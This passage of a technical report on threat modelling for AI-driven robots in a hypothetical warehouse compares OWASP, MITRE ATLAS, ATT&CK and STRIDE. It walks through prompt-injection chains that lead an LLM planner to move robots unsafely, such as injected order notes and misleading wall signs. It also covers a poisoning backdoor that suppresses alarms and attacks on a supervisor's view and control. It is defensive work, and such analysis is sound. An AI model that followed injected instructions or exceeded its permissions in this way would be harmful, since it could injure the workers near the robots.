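| 4 | Supply chain risks | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
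| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Unbounded consumption means that there is no limit on how much work someone can make a model do, so an attacker can overload it or run up the bill. Hidden context exposure is a leak of instructions that developers gave the model and did not intend users to see. Vector and embedding weaknesses are flaws in the index a model searches for relevant documents. Improper output handling means that other software acts on a model's output without checking it.

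Excessive agency is the most useful entry for a system with moving parts. An application has this vulnerability when its developers give it more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, so that it can take damaging actions if its model produces a wrong or manipulated output. According to OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the possible impact depends on which systems the application can interact with. A model that may embarrass its owner when it can only draft e-mails could injure somebody if it had authority over robots.

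A risk's place in the list is a poor substitute for an estimate of its likelihood. For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared its experts' ranking with records of thousands of incidents. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by OWASP (2026), regards it as the risk for which the experts' ranking most clearly matches the records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first again, but would not have made the list on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop it, so that few clean cases reach public databases. That may well be true, but a similar argument could be made for almost any threat that experts fear and that is missing from the records.

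The agent list has a comparable weakness. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that its entries "are not theoretical risks", but they name an incident for only six of the ten. The four without one include insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. These three are the most relevant to a floor where robots, a planner and a supervisor depend on one another's messages.

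OWASP wrote both lists for software applications, so the lists include little about older kinds of AI, such as an image classifier in a robot's camera, and don't arrange attacks into stages. Each list is also limited to ten entries, so it leaves out anything ranked lower.

### Merging the catalogues

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group connected with MITRE, offers a starting point for the merge in *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*. A team using it first draws a data flow diagram and marks the components and flows whose disruption would make the mission fail. It then looks for ATT&CK techniques that could affect them. *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025) instead pairs ATLAS with a general database of AI risks. Whichever catalogues a team picks, it has roughly the same six jobs to do.

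The first is to choose the system boundary. "Mission failure" is too narrow a test for the warehouse, because the robots could ship every order on time and still injure somebody. The team should therefore also mark every component whose misbehaviour could hurt a person. The boundary then includes the planner, the robots, the wireless network, the supervisor and her console. It should also include the order system and the supplier's maintenance connection. A team that included only the machinery would miss W5, because the order notes come from customers.

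Next the team selects techniques. On a companion page, *Question 2*, the center recommends first listing many ways to reach the critical assets, including possible attacks that nobody has yet observed, and then narrowing the list by real-world evidence. The asset types in ATT&CK and the system labels in ATLAS are good filters for the first pass. If the planner uses a language model and the robots use image classifiers, the team needs the generative, agentic and predictive entries. OWASP's 20 entries are few enough to consider one at a time. If the office network connects to the warehouse floor, the Enterprise matrix is relevant too.

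Narrowing the list of attacks by evidence needs more care with machinery than with office computers, because ten recorded industrial campaigns are a small sample. It would be safer to keep an unobserved attack if its worst credible outcome is an injury, and to record the ATLAS maturity label in a separate column. The team should write down why it rejects each technique, because the reason may stop being true. For example, "we have no remote maintenance" no longer holds once a supplier installs it.

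OWASP has mapped its language-model list to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK, which makes duplicates easier to remove. Prompt injection, for example, appears in ATLAS, is first on OWASP's language-model list and is one way to cause agent goal hijack. A workable rule is to merge entries if the attacks they describe use the same entry point, mislead the same controller and would fail against the same safeguard. W5 therefore stays a single row but lists the identifiers of all the entries that describe it, so the team can find the row when a catalogue changes.

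The opposite mistake is to merge entries because they share a name. ATLAS and the industrial matrix both have a tactic called Impact. In ATLAS it covers damage to AI systems, data and business processes, while in the industrial matrix it covers effects on the physical process and on the operators' ability to see and control it. A team that treated the two as one could easily record that the planner was corrupted without checking where the robots went.

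Reconciling the catalogues' levels of detail takes the most judgement. ATLAS has separate entries for searching journals, preprint collections and company blogs, while OWASP has a single supply-chain entry that covers third-party models, training data, adapters (small add-ons that modify a model) and other model files. If the team copied both into its matrix unchanged, several rows would cover what an attacker reads and only one would cover almost everything a supplier could corrupt.

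The entries also differ in kind. A technique in ATT&CK or ATLAS is something an attacker does, excessive agency is a weakness that exists whether or not anybody attacks, and misinformation is an output that can occur without an attacker. Weaknesses, attackers' actions and results therefore belong in separate columns. The team can then split or join entries until each row has one entry point, one misled controller and a testable safeguard. By this standard, attackers' reading habits probably don't need a row. The supply chain needs at least two, one for updates to the planner and one for robot maintenance.

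The fifth job is to link digital steps to physical effects. *BRIDG-ICS* (2025) proposes doing this with a knowledge graph that connects vulnerabilities, data flows and control logic to attacker behaviour from ATT&CK, so that an analyst can trace an attack from a compromised computer to its physical consequence. *BRIDG-ICS* also argues that AI anomaly detectors cannot explain how an intrusion leads to a physical disruption without information about the process and the dependencies between assets.

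A warehouse team can do the same on paper. For each row, the team asks which unsafe control action would follow. A control action is unsafe if it leads to a hazard because a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it, or applies it for too long or too short a time. In W1, the planner gives a command it should not give. In W2, the stop command arrives late. In W4, the onboard program withholds the brake. Someone who knows the robots then has to work out what happens next, because the result depends on speed, load and stopping distance, which no catalogue contains. If nobody can connect a row to an unsafe action, the row probably belongs in the company's ordinary security plan.

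Finally, the team adds rows that no catalogue contains. Some combine techniques, such as W1 and W4, that a catalogue would list separately. Others depend on the layout of the building. For example, if stacked pallets hide one end of an aisle from the supervisor, an attacker who corrupts what her screen shows of that end removes her only information about it. People who work on the floor are more likely to think of that row than someone reading ATT&CK.

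### A chain through all three catalogues

A hypothetical attack shows why the warehouse's threat model needs entries from each catalogue. Suppose the planner is a language-model agent whose developers let it change the robots' settings as well as assign their routes.

| Step | What happens | Catalogue entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker tests wording on a stand-in for the planner's model | ATLAS: AI Attack Staging |
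| 2 | An order note carries a hidden instruction, and the planner follows it | OWASP: prompt injection |
| 3 | The planner has permission to change settings it does not need to change | OWASP: excessive agency |
| 4 | The planner shortens the distance at which robots start to brake | ATT&CK for industrial systems: impairing process control |
| 5 | A loaded robot cannot stop in time and hits a worker | None; the team supplies it |

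If the team used only ATT&CK's industrial matrix, the chain would begin at step 4 with an unauthorised change of settings. The team might then wrongly conclude that stronger passwords would prevent the change, even though the planner has valid permission. If the team used only ATLAS and OWASP, the chain would end with a manipulated model, and nobody would have a reason to ask how far a loaded robot travels.

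The chain also helps in deciding where to spend money. The warehouse cannot observe step 1. Filters may catch some attempts at step 2, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises designing the surrounding system on the assumption that an injection will eventually succeed. Step 3 is the best place to break the chain. If the planner can only assign routes, the hidden instruction may still cause trouble, as in W5, but it cannot change the brakes. Limiting the planner this way costs little and doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

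### KINAITICS

KINAITICS, an EU research project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025, merged existing catalogues in this way. Vicomtech's *AI for cybersecurity reinforcement* lists research centres, companies, a university and an Italian medical foundation among the project's partners. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the project's interests include attacks that cross between computers and physical processes in either direction. An intrusion into a computer can disrupt a physical process, and tampering with a physical measurement can mislead the software that controls the process.

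Early on, the project drew up its own threat matrix from ATT&CK, ATLAS and the threat landscape reports of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Kiriakidis, Kafali and colleagues presented the work at a conference in 2024 as *Building a Use Case-Driven Adversarial Threat Matrix*. As the title indicates, the matrix was organised around particular uses of AI. According to *From Simulation to Healthcare* (Marcheschi, Pisani and Dalmiani, 2026), it guided work on five use cases, for which the partners built seven prototype attack tools and eight defensive ones.

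| Use case | Attacks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation software for designing nuclear facilities | Altered input data; theft of code | Defences detected and blocked over 90% of malicious data points |
| Electronic health records | Phishing for a password, then copying records in bulk | Layered defences judged effective; usability scores from seven people |
| Diagnostic imaging | Poisoned models; altered scans | Tools identified tampered images and models |
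| Web bots | Automated traffic that imitates people | 0.795% false positives; 6.421% false negatives |
| Rail monitoring | Backdoors, altered inputs, server intrusion and physical attacks | The model detected defects again after retraining |

The rail demonstration is the most relevant to cyber-physical systems. The project used poisoning to plant a backdoor in an AI model that looked for structural defects. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears, and in this case a physical trigger made the model suppress its alarms. CORDIS's *Cyber-kinetic attacks using Artificial Intelligence* reports that the model detected the defects correctly after defensive retraining, and dates the public demonstration to 17 September 2025.

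This attack would be hard to describe with a single catalogue. The poisoning belongs in ATLAS, the missing alarm resembles the industrial tactic of inhibiting response functions, and somebody who understands railways has to describe the undetected defect. The demonstration shows that such an attack can work and that retraining can undo it, but not how often either would succeed, since CORDIS gives no number of trials. The defenders also knew that the model was poisoned. On a working railway, operators would see no alarm whether the structure was sound or the alarm had been suppressed, so a matrix row for this attack should list a separate check, such as periodic inspection by people, as well as retraining.

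The other results vary in quality. For web bots, Marcheschi and colleagues cite a page by the security vendor Radware for the false-negative rate, so it is unclear whether the project measured the figures itself. In one place they credit the low false-positive rate to models trained by reinforcement learning, and in another to a supervised model. For imaging, they give no detection rate. They call radiologists indispensable for spotting "imperceptible perturbations". A radiologist cannot see a truly imperceptible change, but can notice that the model's diagnosis doesn't fit the scan.

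The health-records case simulated a whole attack. A bot gathered staff addresses from public pages, an automated tool wrote phishing e-mails, a copied website collected a password, and the attacker used the password to download patient records. Because the password was valid, the last defence was software that flagged unusual behaviour, such as a sudden flood of requests, and a person who reviewed the alerts. The project planned to measure the percentages of attacks detected and blocked, but Marcheschi and colleagues report neither.

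Seven cybersecurity experts rated the tools' usability at an average of 68.2 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire, with individual scores from 55 to 87.5. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 57 to 79, too wide to show whether the tools are mediocre or good. The experts were also volunteers at demonstration workshops, and a nurse at the end of a night shift might rate the same alerts differently.

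CORDIS also reports that the project's decision-support tool made detection up to 60% faster and mitigation up to 70% faster. These are best-case figures, and CORDIS gives no baseline for them.

### How far KINAITICS supports its matrix

These results are better evidence for the defences than for the matrix, because a detector can block 90% of malicious data points however its designers identified the threat. A better test of the matrix would be whether a team using it finds attacks that a team using only ATT&CK or ATLAS misses. Neither Marcheschi and colleagues nor CORDIS reports such a comparison, and readers of the paper cannot make one themselves because it does not print the matrix's rows.

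The choice of use cases limits the result further. Web bots and stolen health records are serious problems, but they belong to office security. Errors in nuclear simulations and medical scans can lead to physical harm, but only if an engineer or doctor relies on them. The rail model is the closest to machinery, but it raises alarms rather than driving trains. KINAITICS therefore gives limited support for merging catalogues when AI advises people, and almost none for the harder case of a robot moving with a person in its path.

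The matrix's age is also a problem. The project document on it that Marcheschi and colleagues cite dates from January 2024. ATLAS added its Command and Control tactic in April 2024 and Lateral Movement in October 2025, and OWASP's list for agents came out after the project had ended. According to the Lateral Movement entry, AI agents may be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts, a weakness similar to the one in the warehouse chain.

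There are still good reasons to build a matrix around use cases. The Enterprise and industrial matrices together contain 305 techniques and 505 sub-techniques, not counting those in ATLAS, and a team has no principled way to discard most of them without a particular system in mind. Physical effects also depend on the site. Changing a setting could make an office warm in one building and crush someone's foot in another. A team can also test a row about a specific system, as KINAITICS did with its attack tools.

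However, a use case directs attention to the attacks its writers already had in mind. A hospital that built its matrix around phishing for health records would have little reason to include a row about altered settings on an infusion pump. The warehouse team can reduce this risk with fairly little effort by choosing use cases with different worst outcomes, such as a collision, a blocked exit and a robot that will not stop, and then rechecking the rejected techniques against all of these use cases.

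## Attack surfaces between the operator, the AI and the actuator

In STRIDE, a team goes through a diagram of the system and asks at each point whether any of six types of threat could arise, whereas published catalogues start from what attackers do. The definitions below follow Microsoft, which developed STRIDE for software, and the examples come from the warehouse.

| Type | Definition | Warehouse example |
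|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Using another user's login details | An intruder logs in as the supervisor |
| Tampering | Maliciously changing stored data or data in transit | An intruder changes a route on its way to a robot |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A technician changes the sensor settings and later denies it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing information to people who should not have it | A burglar reads camera images to learn when the floor is empty |
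| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable to its valid users | An intruder crashes the supervisor's console while she is trying to stop a robot |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more access than one should have | An order clerk's account gains the power to assign routes |

This definition of spoofing doesn't suit machinery well, because many machines accept messages without any login to steal. The forged aisle-status message in row W1 is an example of spoofing without a stolen login. The broader wording in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, "making false identity claims", covers such cases.

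### Elements and interactions

A team can apply STRIDE in two ways. In the per-element version, the team considers each part of the diagram separately and checks only the threat types that usually apply to that kind of part. A process is open to all six. A data store is open to tampering, repudiation, information disclosure and denial of service, and a data flow is open to the same types except repudiation. People and outside systems are open to spoofing and repudiation.

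In the per-interaction version, the team considers a sender and a receiver together with what passes between them, which can reveal problems that neither end shows by itself. For example, an intruder might record a genuine "aisle clear" message and resend it an hour later, when a worker is in the aisle. The console and the planner are both working, and nobody has altered the message. A team that considers the message together with its receiver is more likely to ask how long the planner should rely on it.

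*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, by Tuma and Scandariato, tested the two versions of STRIDE on 110 students in 2018. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment with 45 master's students, who worked almost entirely in pairs on the design of a home monitoring system.

| Average per team | 2018, per element | 2018, per interaction | 2022, per element | 2022, per interaction |
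|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.33 | 5.90 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |

The per-element teams did slightly better in 2018 and slightly worse in 2022, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The 2022 experiment did not show that the versions are equally good either, which isn't surprising with only 22 teams. Scores were lower that year, probably because the teams were smaller and had about half the time. According to Mbaka and Tuma, the 2018 experiment did find a significant difference in recall, the share of the real threats that a team finds. They did not measure recall, although it matters most to a team worried about missing threats.

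Students using either version found fewer cases of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other threat types. A team should probably set aside time for these two.

### A robot directed by a language model

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) applies the per-interaction version to a ground robot that follows plans written by a language model. An operator gives a task to an edge server, a computer near the robot. The server adds stored context, safety rules and a description of the scene to the task, and sends the result as a prompt to a language model in the cloud. The model returns a plan, which a program called the orchestrator turns into commands and sends to the robot over a wireless link.

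The data flow diagram by Nagaraja and colleagues has six processes, three data stores, 26 data flows and five external entities: the operator, the language model, an external camera, an information service and the robot's physical surroundings. Analysing it element by element would mean considering 136 combinations of element and threat type. They instead draw one trust boundary around the edge server and another around the robot, and focus on six crossings where the security assumptions change.

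| Crossing | What passes | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and edge server | Tasks in, status reports out | Somebody alters the status reports to hide unsafe behaviour |
| Edge server and language model | Prompts out, plans back | The model returns a well-formed plan that calls for full speed in a confined space |
| External camera and edge server | Video in | Somebody replaces the camera with a false video source |
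| Information service | Maps, weather and other context in | The service supplies a false map |
| Edge server and robot | Commands out, status and sensor data back | Somebody replays an old command that is no longer safe |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement out, observations in | Somebody interferes with the robot's positioning signals |

The language model is outside both boundaries because the robot's owner doesn't control it. Nagaraja and colleagues treat it as an untrusted adviser whose plans may be unsafe even when nobody has attacked it. They leave out poisoned training data, groups of robots and attackers who already have privileged access.

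The threats fall into three categories. Conventional cyber threats include stolen passwords and intercepted messages. Adversarial threats mislead the software that interprets sensor data. Conversational threats, such as prompt injection, act through the language a model reads. All three can occur at the same connection between components. On the wireless link, for example, an intruder could alter a command or distort the camera data, and an instruction written on a wall could reach the language model in a genuine image. A company that assigns network security and AI security to separate teams should therefore have both examine this link.

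Repudiation, which the students often missed, is a threat at every crossing. Nagaraja and colleagues trace it to the fact that no component keeps tamper-evident logs. Without such logs, investigators could not establish whether the operator, the plan, a sensor or an intruder had caused a collision.

### Three routes from an input to a movement

Nagaraja and colleagues trace three attacks from an outside input to an unsafe movement. They identify an architectural weakness behind each but don't propose safeguards. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews defences that would help.

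In the shortest attack, a malicious operator, or somebody using an operator's account, types a task that contains a prompt injection. The interface checks the form of the task but not its intent, the language model writes an unsafe plan, and the orchestrator sends the commands. No component between the operator and the robot independently checks whether the plan is safe, so safety depends on the model refusing the task. A separate plan checker that can block commands would stop the attack. Liu and colleagues describe several, including one that translates safety rules into formal logic and removes steps that violate them. A checker built on the same language model would be a poor choice, because the same injection might work on both.

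The second attack begins with text or an image in front of the external camera. Vision software turns the scene into a written description, the server adds it to the prompt, and the language model follows words from the scene as if the operator had written them. Nagaraja and colleagues call this weakness cross-modal translation. In an older robot, a misleading image might cause an object to be misclassified, but here it can change the whole plan. To prevent this, the system needs to track where each piece of information came from and limit what each source can change. Liu and colleagues would let text in the surroundings contribute to the robot's representation of the scene but not override the operator's goal. Software outside the language model should enforce this limit, because a label inside the prompt is more text that the model may ignore.

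The third attack comes through the information service. While writing a plan, the language model may look things up with tools run by its cloud provider. A compromised service could return a false notice that the site has suspended obstacle avoidance. The owner can neither see nor control this exchange, and the edge server receives only the finished plan, with no record of the lookup. The exchange doesn't directly cross either trust boundary, so a team that examined only the arrows crossing those boundaries would miss it. The owner could block the attack by turning off the provider's tools and sending every lookup through the edge server, which could allow only approved services and log their answers.

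All three attacks pass through the orchestrator before the robot moves, so a good plan checker there would give some protection against each. However, the checker must not take its rules from the prompt, or the false notice could change the rules as well as the plan. The warehouse's onboard brake meets this requirement because it works whatever route the planner assigns.

An attack may also outlast the input that started it. If the server saves injected text in its session memory, it may add that text to later prompts after the attacker has gone. The server should check the source of anything it saves, and its operators need a way to remove bad entries.

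Nagaraja and colleagues worked from a diagram and have not yet tested the attacks on a physical robot. The evidence that an attack can run all the way from injection to movement is strongest for typed instructions, which other researchers have used to make real robots act harmfully. For the other two routes, Nagaraja and colleagues cite attacks on language models in general, which are evidence that the injection can work but not that a robot would then move. However, Liu and colleagues list a 2026 study that tested instructions on paper with a real robot.

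### Where an attack first enters

Liu and colleagues cover a wider range of systems, namely robots and other machines in which large general-purpose AI models help to perceive, plan or act. They collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026, and sorted them into five layers and twelve surfaces. They define a surface as the earliest boundary at which an adversary can directly make the system's information untrustworthy, so each surface is one part of what security engineers usually call the attack surface.

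| Layer | Surface | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | Models, training data and components | 16 | 12 |
| External information | User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| External information | Context and memory | 2 | 2 |
| External information | Signs, screens and other meaningful objects | 10 | 5 |
| External information | Sensors and perception | 29 | 20 |
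| External information | World state, such as object positions | 4 | 8 |
| Cognition and decision | Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Cognition and decision | Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Cognition and decision | Action interfaces, such as code and tool calls | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Control software, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
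| Physical execution | Direct control of movement and stopping | 5 | 18 |

Liu and colleagues describe an attack as ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩, where B₀ is the first boundary the adversary compromises, M is the mechanism, P is the path through the system and E is the final effect. They keep mechanism separate from surface because the same technique can enter in several places. A prompt injection may come from the user, a stored document, a screen on the wall or another robot, and each source needs a different defence. Several techniques can also target the same surface. An attacker can mislead a camera, for example, with a printed patch, a beam of light or a hidden trigger planted during training. If the warehouse team records a threat only as "prompt injection", it cannot tell where to put the safeguard.

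The table excludes the final physical error for a similar reason. Almost any successful attack on a robot may end in a wrong movement, so counting that as a surface would group most attacks together and hide how they began. Direct control of movement and stopping counts as the entry point only when the adversary manipulates it without going through an earlier stage, for example by changing the commands to a motor.

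Research clusters around perception and action interfaces, each of which appears in half of the attack records. Defences cluster even more near the end of the loop, with 46 of the 61 covering action interfaces. Liu and colleagues attribute this to engineers wanting a last barrier in front of a model they can't fully trust. Such a barrier may stop a dangerous movement, but it won't detect the false entry in memory that keeps producing dangerous plans, and relying on it alone can cause frequent unnecessary stops.

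These counts are a poor guide to where attacks enter, because Liu and colleagues count a study under every surface it involves, including surfaces the attack reaches only later. All 29 attack records under action interfaces also appear under at least one other surface. One is a well-known study of harmful instructions typed to robots, which also appears under user instructions and task planning. By Liu and colleagues' own rule, that attack enters through the user's instruction. The cluster at action interfaces therefore partly reflects where attacks end up.

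Researchers have paid little attention to context and memory, control software and networks, and communication between robots. Few studies also attack the world state directly, though several defences rely on it being correct. Liu and colleagues warn that the number of papers on a surface reflects academic interest, not how dangerous attacks on it are. In the warehouse, W1 corrupts the planner's map through an unchecked message, W2 overloads the network and W5 arrives in text the planner reads as context, so all three use little-studied surfaces.

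None of the twelve surfaces fits W3, in which an attacker corrupts what the supervisor sees on her screen. The survey covers information entering the AI system, whereas Nagaraja and colleagues also include false status reports to the operator. A warehouse team using the twelve surfaces as a checklist would need to add one for the people who supervise the machines.

### Language models, machinery or the join between them

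Researchers disagree about what causes these weaknesses, and the cause affects which ones a better language model would fix. In their February 2026 survey, *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues compare two common explanations and argue for a third.

One explanation is that the fault lies in the language model. Attackers can use prompts to make a model break its safety rules, or plant hidden triggers in its training data. Ma and colleagues cite research in which a model's words were safe but the actions it generated were not. On this view, the main remedies are better training and stricter control of the model's inputs.

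The other common explanation is that the problem lies in cyber-physical engineering, since many attacks need no language model. Sound waves can make a gyroscope report motion that isn't happening, an intruder on a car's internal network can operate its brakes, and delays alone can make a control loop unstable. The main remedies are better sensors, authenticated commands and controllers that tolerate disturbances.

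Ma and colleagues accept that both kinds of weakness exist but argue that many failures come from joining the two. One of their examples is an instruction to grasp a fragile glass quickly. The instruction makes sense, and a model may understand it perfectly, but the necessary acceleration can exceed what friction allows, so the glass slips or breaks. They describe the general problem with three layers, each of which finds the best answer to its own question:

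g\* ∈ arg max U(g | x)

τ\* ∈ arg min J₁(τ | g\*, ŝ)

u\* ∈ arg min J₂(u | τ\*, ŝ)

The first layer chooses the goal g\* that best fits the instruction x. The second finds the optimal path τ\* to that goal, given ŝ, the estimated state of the world. The third finds the control signals u\* that best follow the path. These steps do not guarantee that the combined result is safe in the actual state of the world. Each layer also passes on only part of its information. A planner may turn "move carefully, someone is nearby" into a list of coordinates, which doesn't show the motor controller that a small deviation matters more than usual. Even a controller that enforces every speed and force limit may be carrying out a dangerous goal.

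This argument is persuasive about where to put checks. A text filter can't predict that a glass will slip, and a motor controller can't detect that a destination is forbidden unless somebody supplies that information. The argument is weaker as a general account of security failures. The glass example involves no attacker, and Ma and colleagues don't measure how many failures each explanation covers. The problem also isn't specific to language models, since the Learjet's computer worked as designed but used a false process model.

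A team can settle the question for each row by imagining a conventional planner in place of the language model. W1 would remain, because any planner that accepts unchecked messages can be misled. W5 would probably disappear, because a conventional planner would not treat text in an order note as instructions. The hypothetical attack that shortened the robots' braking distance needed both a model that followed the note and engineers who had let the planner change the brakes, so it belongs to the join, and a change on either side could prevent it.

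### Threats to materials and energy

STRIDE's standard definitions mostly concern data and access to computers, so they are little help in thinking about someone who cuts a brake cable or puts the wrong chemical in a tank. In 2013, an intruder tampered with the chemical settings at a water treatment plant in Chatsworth, Georgia, affecting about 400 residents. *LLM-Assisted CPSTRIDE Threat Modeling for Critical Water Infrastructure* (Elleman, Christian and Hale) cites this case as one that computer security measures would not have been designed to catch.

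Their extension, CPSTRIDE, keeps the six initials but widens the definitions to include materials and energy. Authentication becomes authenticity, so a counterfeit chemical counts as spoofing, as a false login does. Tampering includes mechanical sabotage. Confidentiality becomes containment, which means preventing anyone from taking data, material or energy out without permission. The matching threat changes from information disclosure to interception, which includes diverting water or electricity.

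Elleman and colleagues also change the diagram, marking each part as cyber, physical or both and adding two kinds of element. Links are the pathways that things travel along, such as pipes or radio frequencies, and devices are machines, sensors and actuators. In the warehouse, the aisle would be a link and each robot a device. Without touching a computer, an attacker could commit a form of spoofing with a pallet much heavier than its label says, or cause denial of service by parking a truck across the loading door.

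CPSTRIDE also drops the rules about which threats apply to which elements, so every element is checked against all six threat types. This avoids ruling out a physical attack in advance but makes the analysis much longer. The example water plant has 91 elements, giving 546 combinations of element and threat type, which Elleman and colleagues worked through with the help of a language model. They found that aerial or underwater drones could threaten 53 elements, and judged that traditional STRIDE would probably have missed these threats. They don't report a STRIDE analysis of the same plant for comparison, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

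CPSTRIDE's wider definitions help a team find physical threats but not rank them, so a matrix built with CPSTRIDE still needs a column for physical effect.

### A misleading sign

A sign on a wall is hard to classify because the robot both works in its surroundings and gets information from them. Suppose the warehouse robots send camera images to the planner. Without entering the network or touching a robot, an attacker could put up a sign saying that an aisle is open to robots even though a worker is in it.

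Nagaraja and colleagues treat the surroundings as an external entity in the diagram, and a deceptive sign as spoofing of that entity. This works reasonably well for a false sign but less well when somebody removes a genuine warning, because the usual per-element rules allow only spoofing and repudiation for external entities. CPSTRIDE would let the team record the removal as tampering.

Liu and colleagues divide the case differently. If the camera and software read the sign correctly, the attack enters through the meaningful objects around the robot, and the fault lies in giving the sign too much authority. If the attacker corrupts the image or another raw signal, the attack enters through the sensors. The line is less clear than it looks, because they put printed patches under sensors although a camera may record a patch quite accurately. A more practical test is whether the robot reads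 the sign as a person would. The warehouse team could then add two rows to its matrix:

| Row | Entry point | Controller misled | Physical effect | Attacker knowledge needed | Existing safeguard | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W6 | False sign that the software reads correctly | Planner | Robots enter an aisle where somebody is working | Low / low | Onboard brake | Low |
| W7 | Genuine sign altered so that the software misreads it | Planner | Robots enter an aisle where somebody is working | Medium / low | Onboard brake | Low |

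Better vision software could reduce the risk in W7 but not in W6, where the software already reads the sign correctly. A filter for malicious text probably wouldn't help with W6 either, since "aisle open" is ordinary text for a sign. Ma and colleagues describe research in which AI agents often accepted text in their surroundings as true, so software that reads signs more accurately might even follow false ones more reliably.

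The planner can't ignore signs, because some warn of wet floors or people at work. A sensible rule would let a sign make a robot more cautious but never less. A robot could slow down or avoid an aisle because of a sign, but only the supervisor's console could open the aisle to it. This would also protect people from honest mistakes, such as a worker forgetting to take down an old sign.

Under this rule, anyone with a "closed" sign could stop the robots. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which researchers exploited a robot's safety responses to make it stop repeatedly. In the warehouse, stopped robots could block the way out of an aisle, as in W5. The planner should therefore alert the supervisor whenever a sign conflicts with its record of an aisle, and send the waiting robots somewhere that leaves the exits clear.

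## The human operator as a target and as a defence

Several of the warehouse's safeguards depend on the supervisor. She receives the planner's alerts about conflicting signs, looks across the floor when her screen may be wrong, and stops the robots. She might open a malicious attachment or give away a password, as office threat models usually assume of users, but an attacker may also want to influence what she does next.

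A matrix should describe the operator as it describes the planner, as a controller with inputs, a process model and powers to act. Her inputs include her screen, her view of the floor, alarms and telephone calls. An attacker can interfere with her inputs, her process model or her powers without stealing her password.

Huang and Zhu (2023), in *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security*, divide the path from input to action into perception, attention, memory and mental operations such as deciding, and describe attacks on each. Some attackers exploit lapses in attention, and others cause them. In the warehouse, an intruder might wait until the end of a night shift or set off fifty alarms at noon. Better staffing would help against the first, but stopping the second would probably require changes to the alarm system.

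### Four conditions of effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing a system can reliably reduce its risks only if she knows enough about the situation, has the power to change what happens, is in control of her own actions, and wants to do the job properly. On their account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An operator who lacks any of those three is therefore a weak safeguard and also the wrong person to blame.

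*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two research institutions, treats these conditions as assets to protect from attackers. The threats and measures below are examples for the warehouse.

| Condition | Threat | Protective measure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | An intruder makes the screen show an occupied aisle as empty | A view of the aisle that doesn't use the screen's data |
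| Power to intervene | An intruder delays the stop command | A stop circuit separate from the wireless network |
| Control over her own actions | False alarms or long shifts exhaust her attention | Fewer alarms, shorter shifts and a colleague who can take over |
| Suitable motives | She intends harm, or a bonus for speed makes her reluctant to stop the robots | A second person's approval for changes to safety settings; no penalty for stopping |

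An operator's power to intervene is easy to overestimate. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that seem to work but make no real difference, such as a broken stop button. The threat in row W2 of the specimen matrix creates one, because the console accepts the stop command while the robots keep moving. The team should therefore test the command by watching a robot rather than relying on the console's confirmation.

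Operators may also see their job differently when their choices make no difference. In a drone-oversight experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. A supervisor who can only click "approve" may reasonably stop thinking of the robots' safety as her responsibility.

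Motives are the hardest of the four to protect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may not be able to prevent people with ill intentions from doing the job badly, but suggests that more satisfying work could make suitable motives more likely. Better job design therefore helps with boredom but not with sabotage. Requiring a second person's approval gives some protection against sabotage, but operators should never need approval to stop a robot, because the delay could injure someone.

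### Attacks on view and control

Six techniques in ATT&CK's industrial matrix concern what operators can see or change. All six belong to its Impact tactic, and MITRE gives past cases for each.

| Technique | Effect on the operator | Past case |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of view | She temporarily can't see the state of the process | An attacker shut an investigator out of the network in the Maroochy water breach |
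| Loss of view | She can't see it until somebody attends to the equipment | Attackers changed controller passwords at US water utilities in 2026 |
| Manipulation of view | She sees a false state | Stuxnet |
| Denial of control | She temporarily can't change the process | Dallas staff could not switch off false siren alarms from their headquarters in 2017 |
| Loss of control | She can't give commands even after the interference ends | An attack on a German steel mill led to the uncontrolled shutdown of a blast furnace |
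| Manipulation of control | Somebody else changes the process | A student replayed tram signals in Łódź, Poland, derailing four trams |

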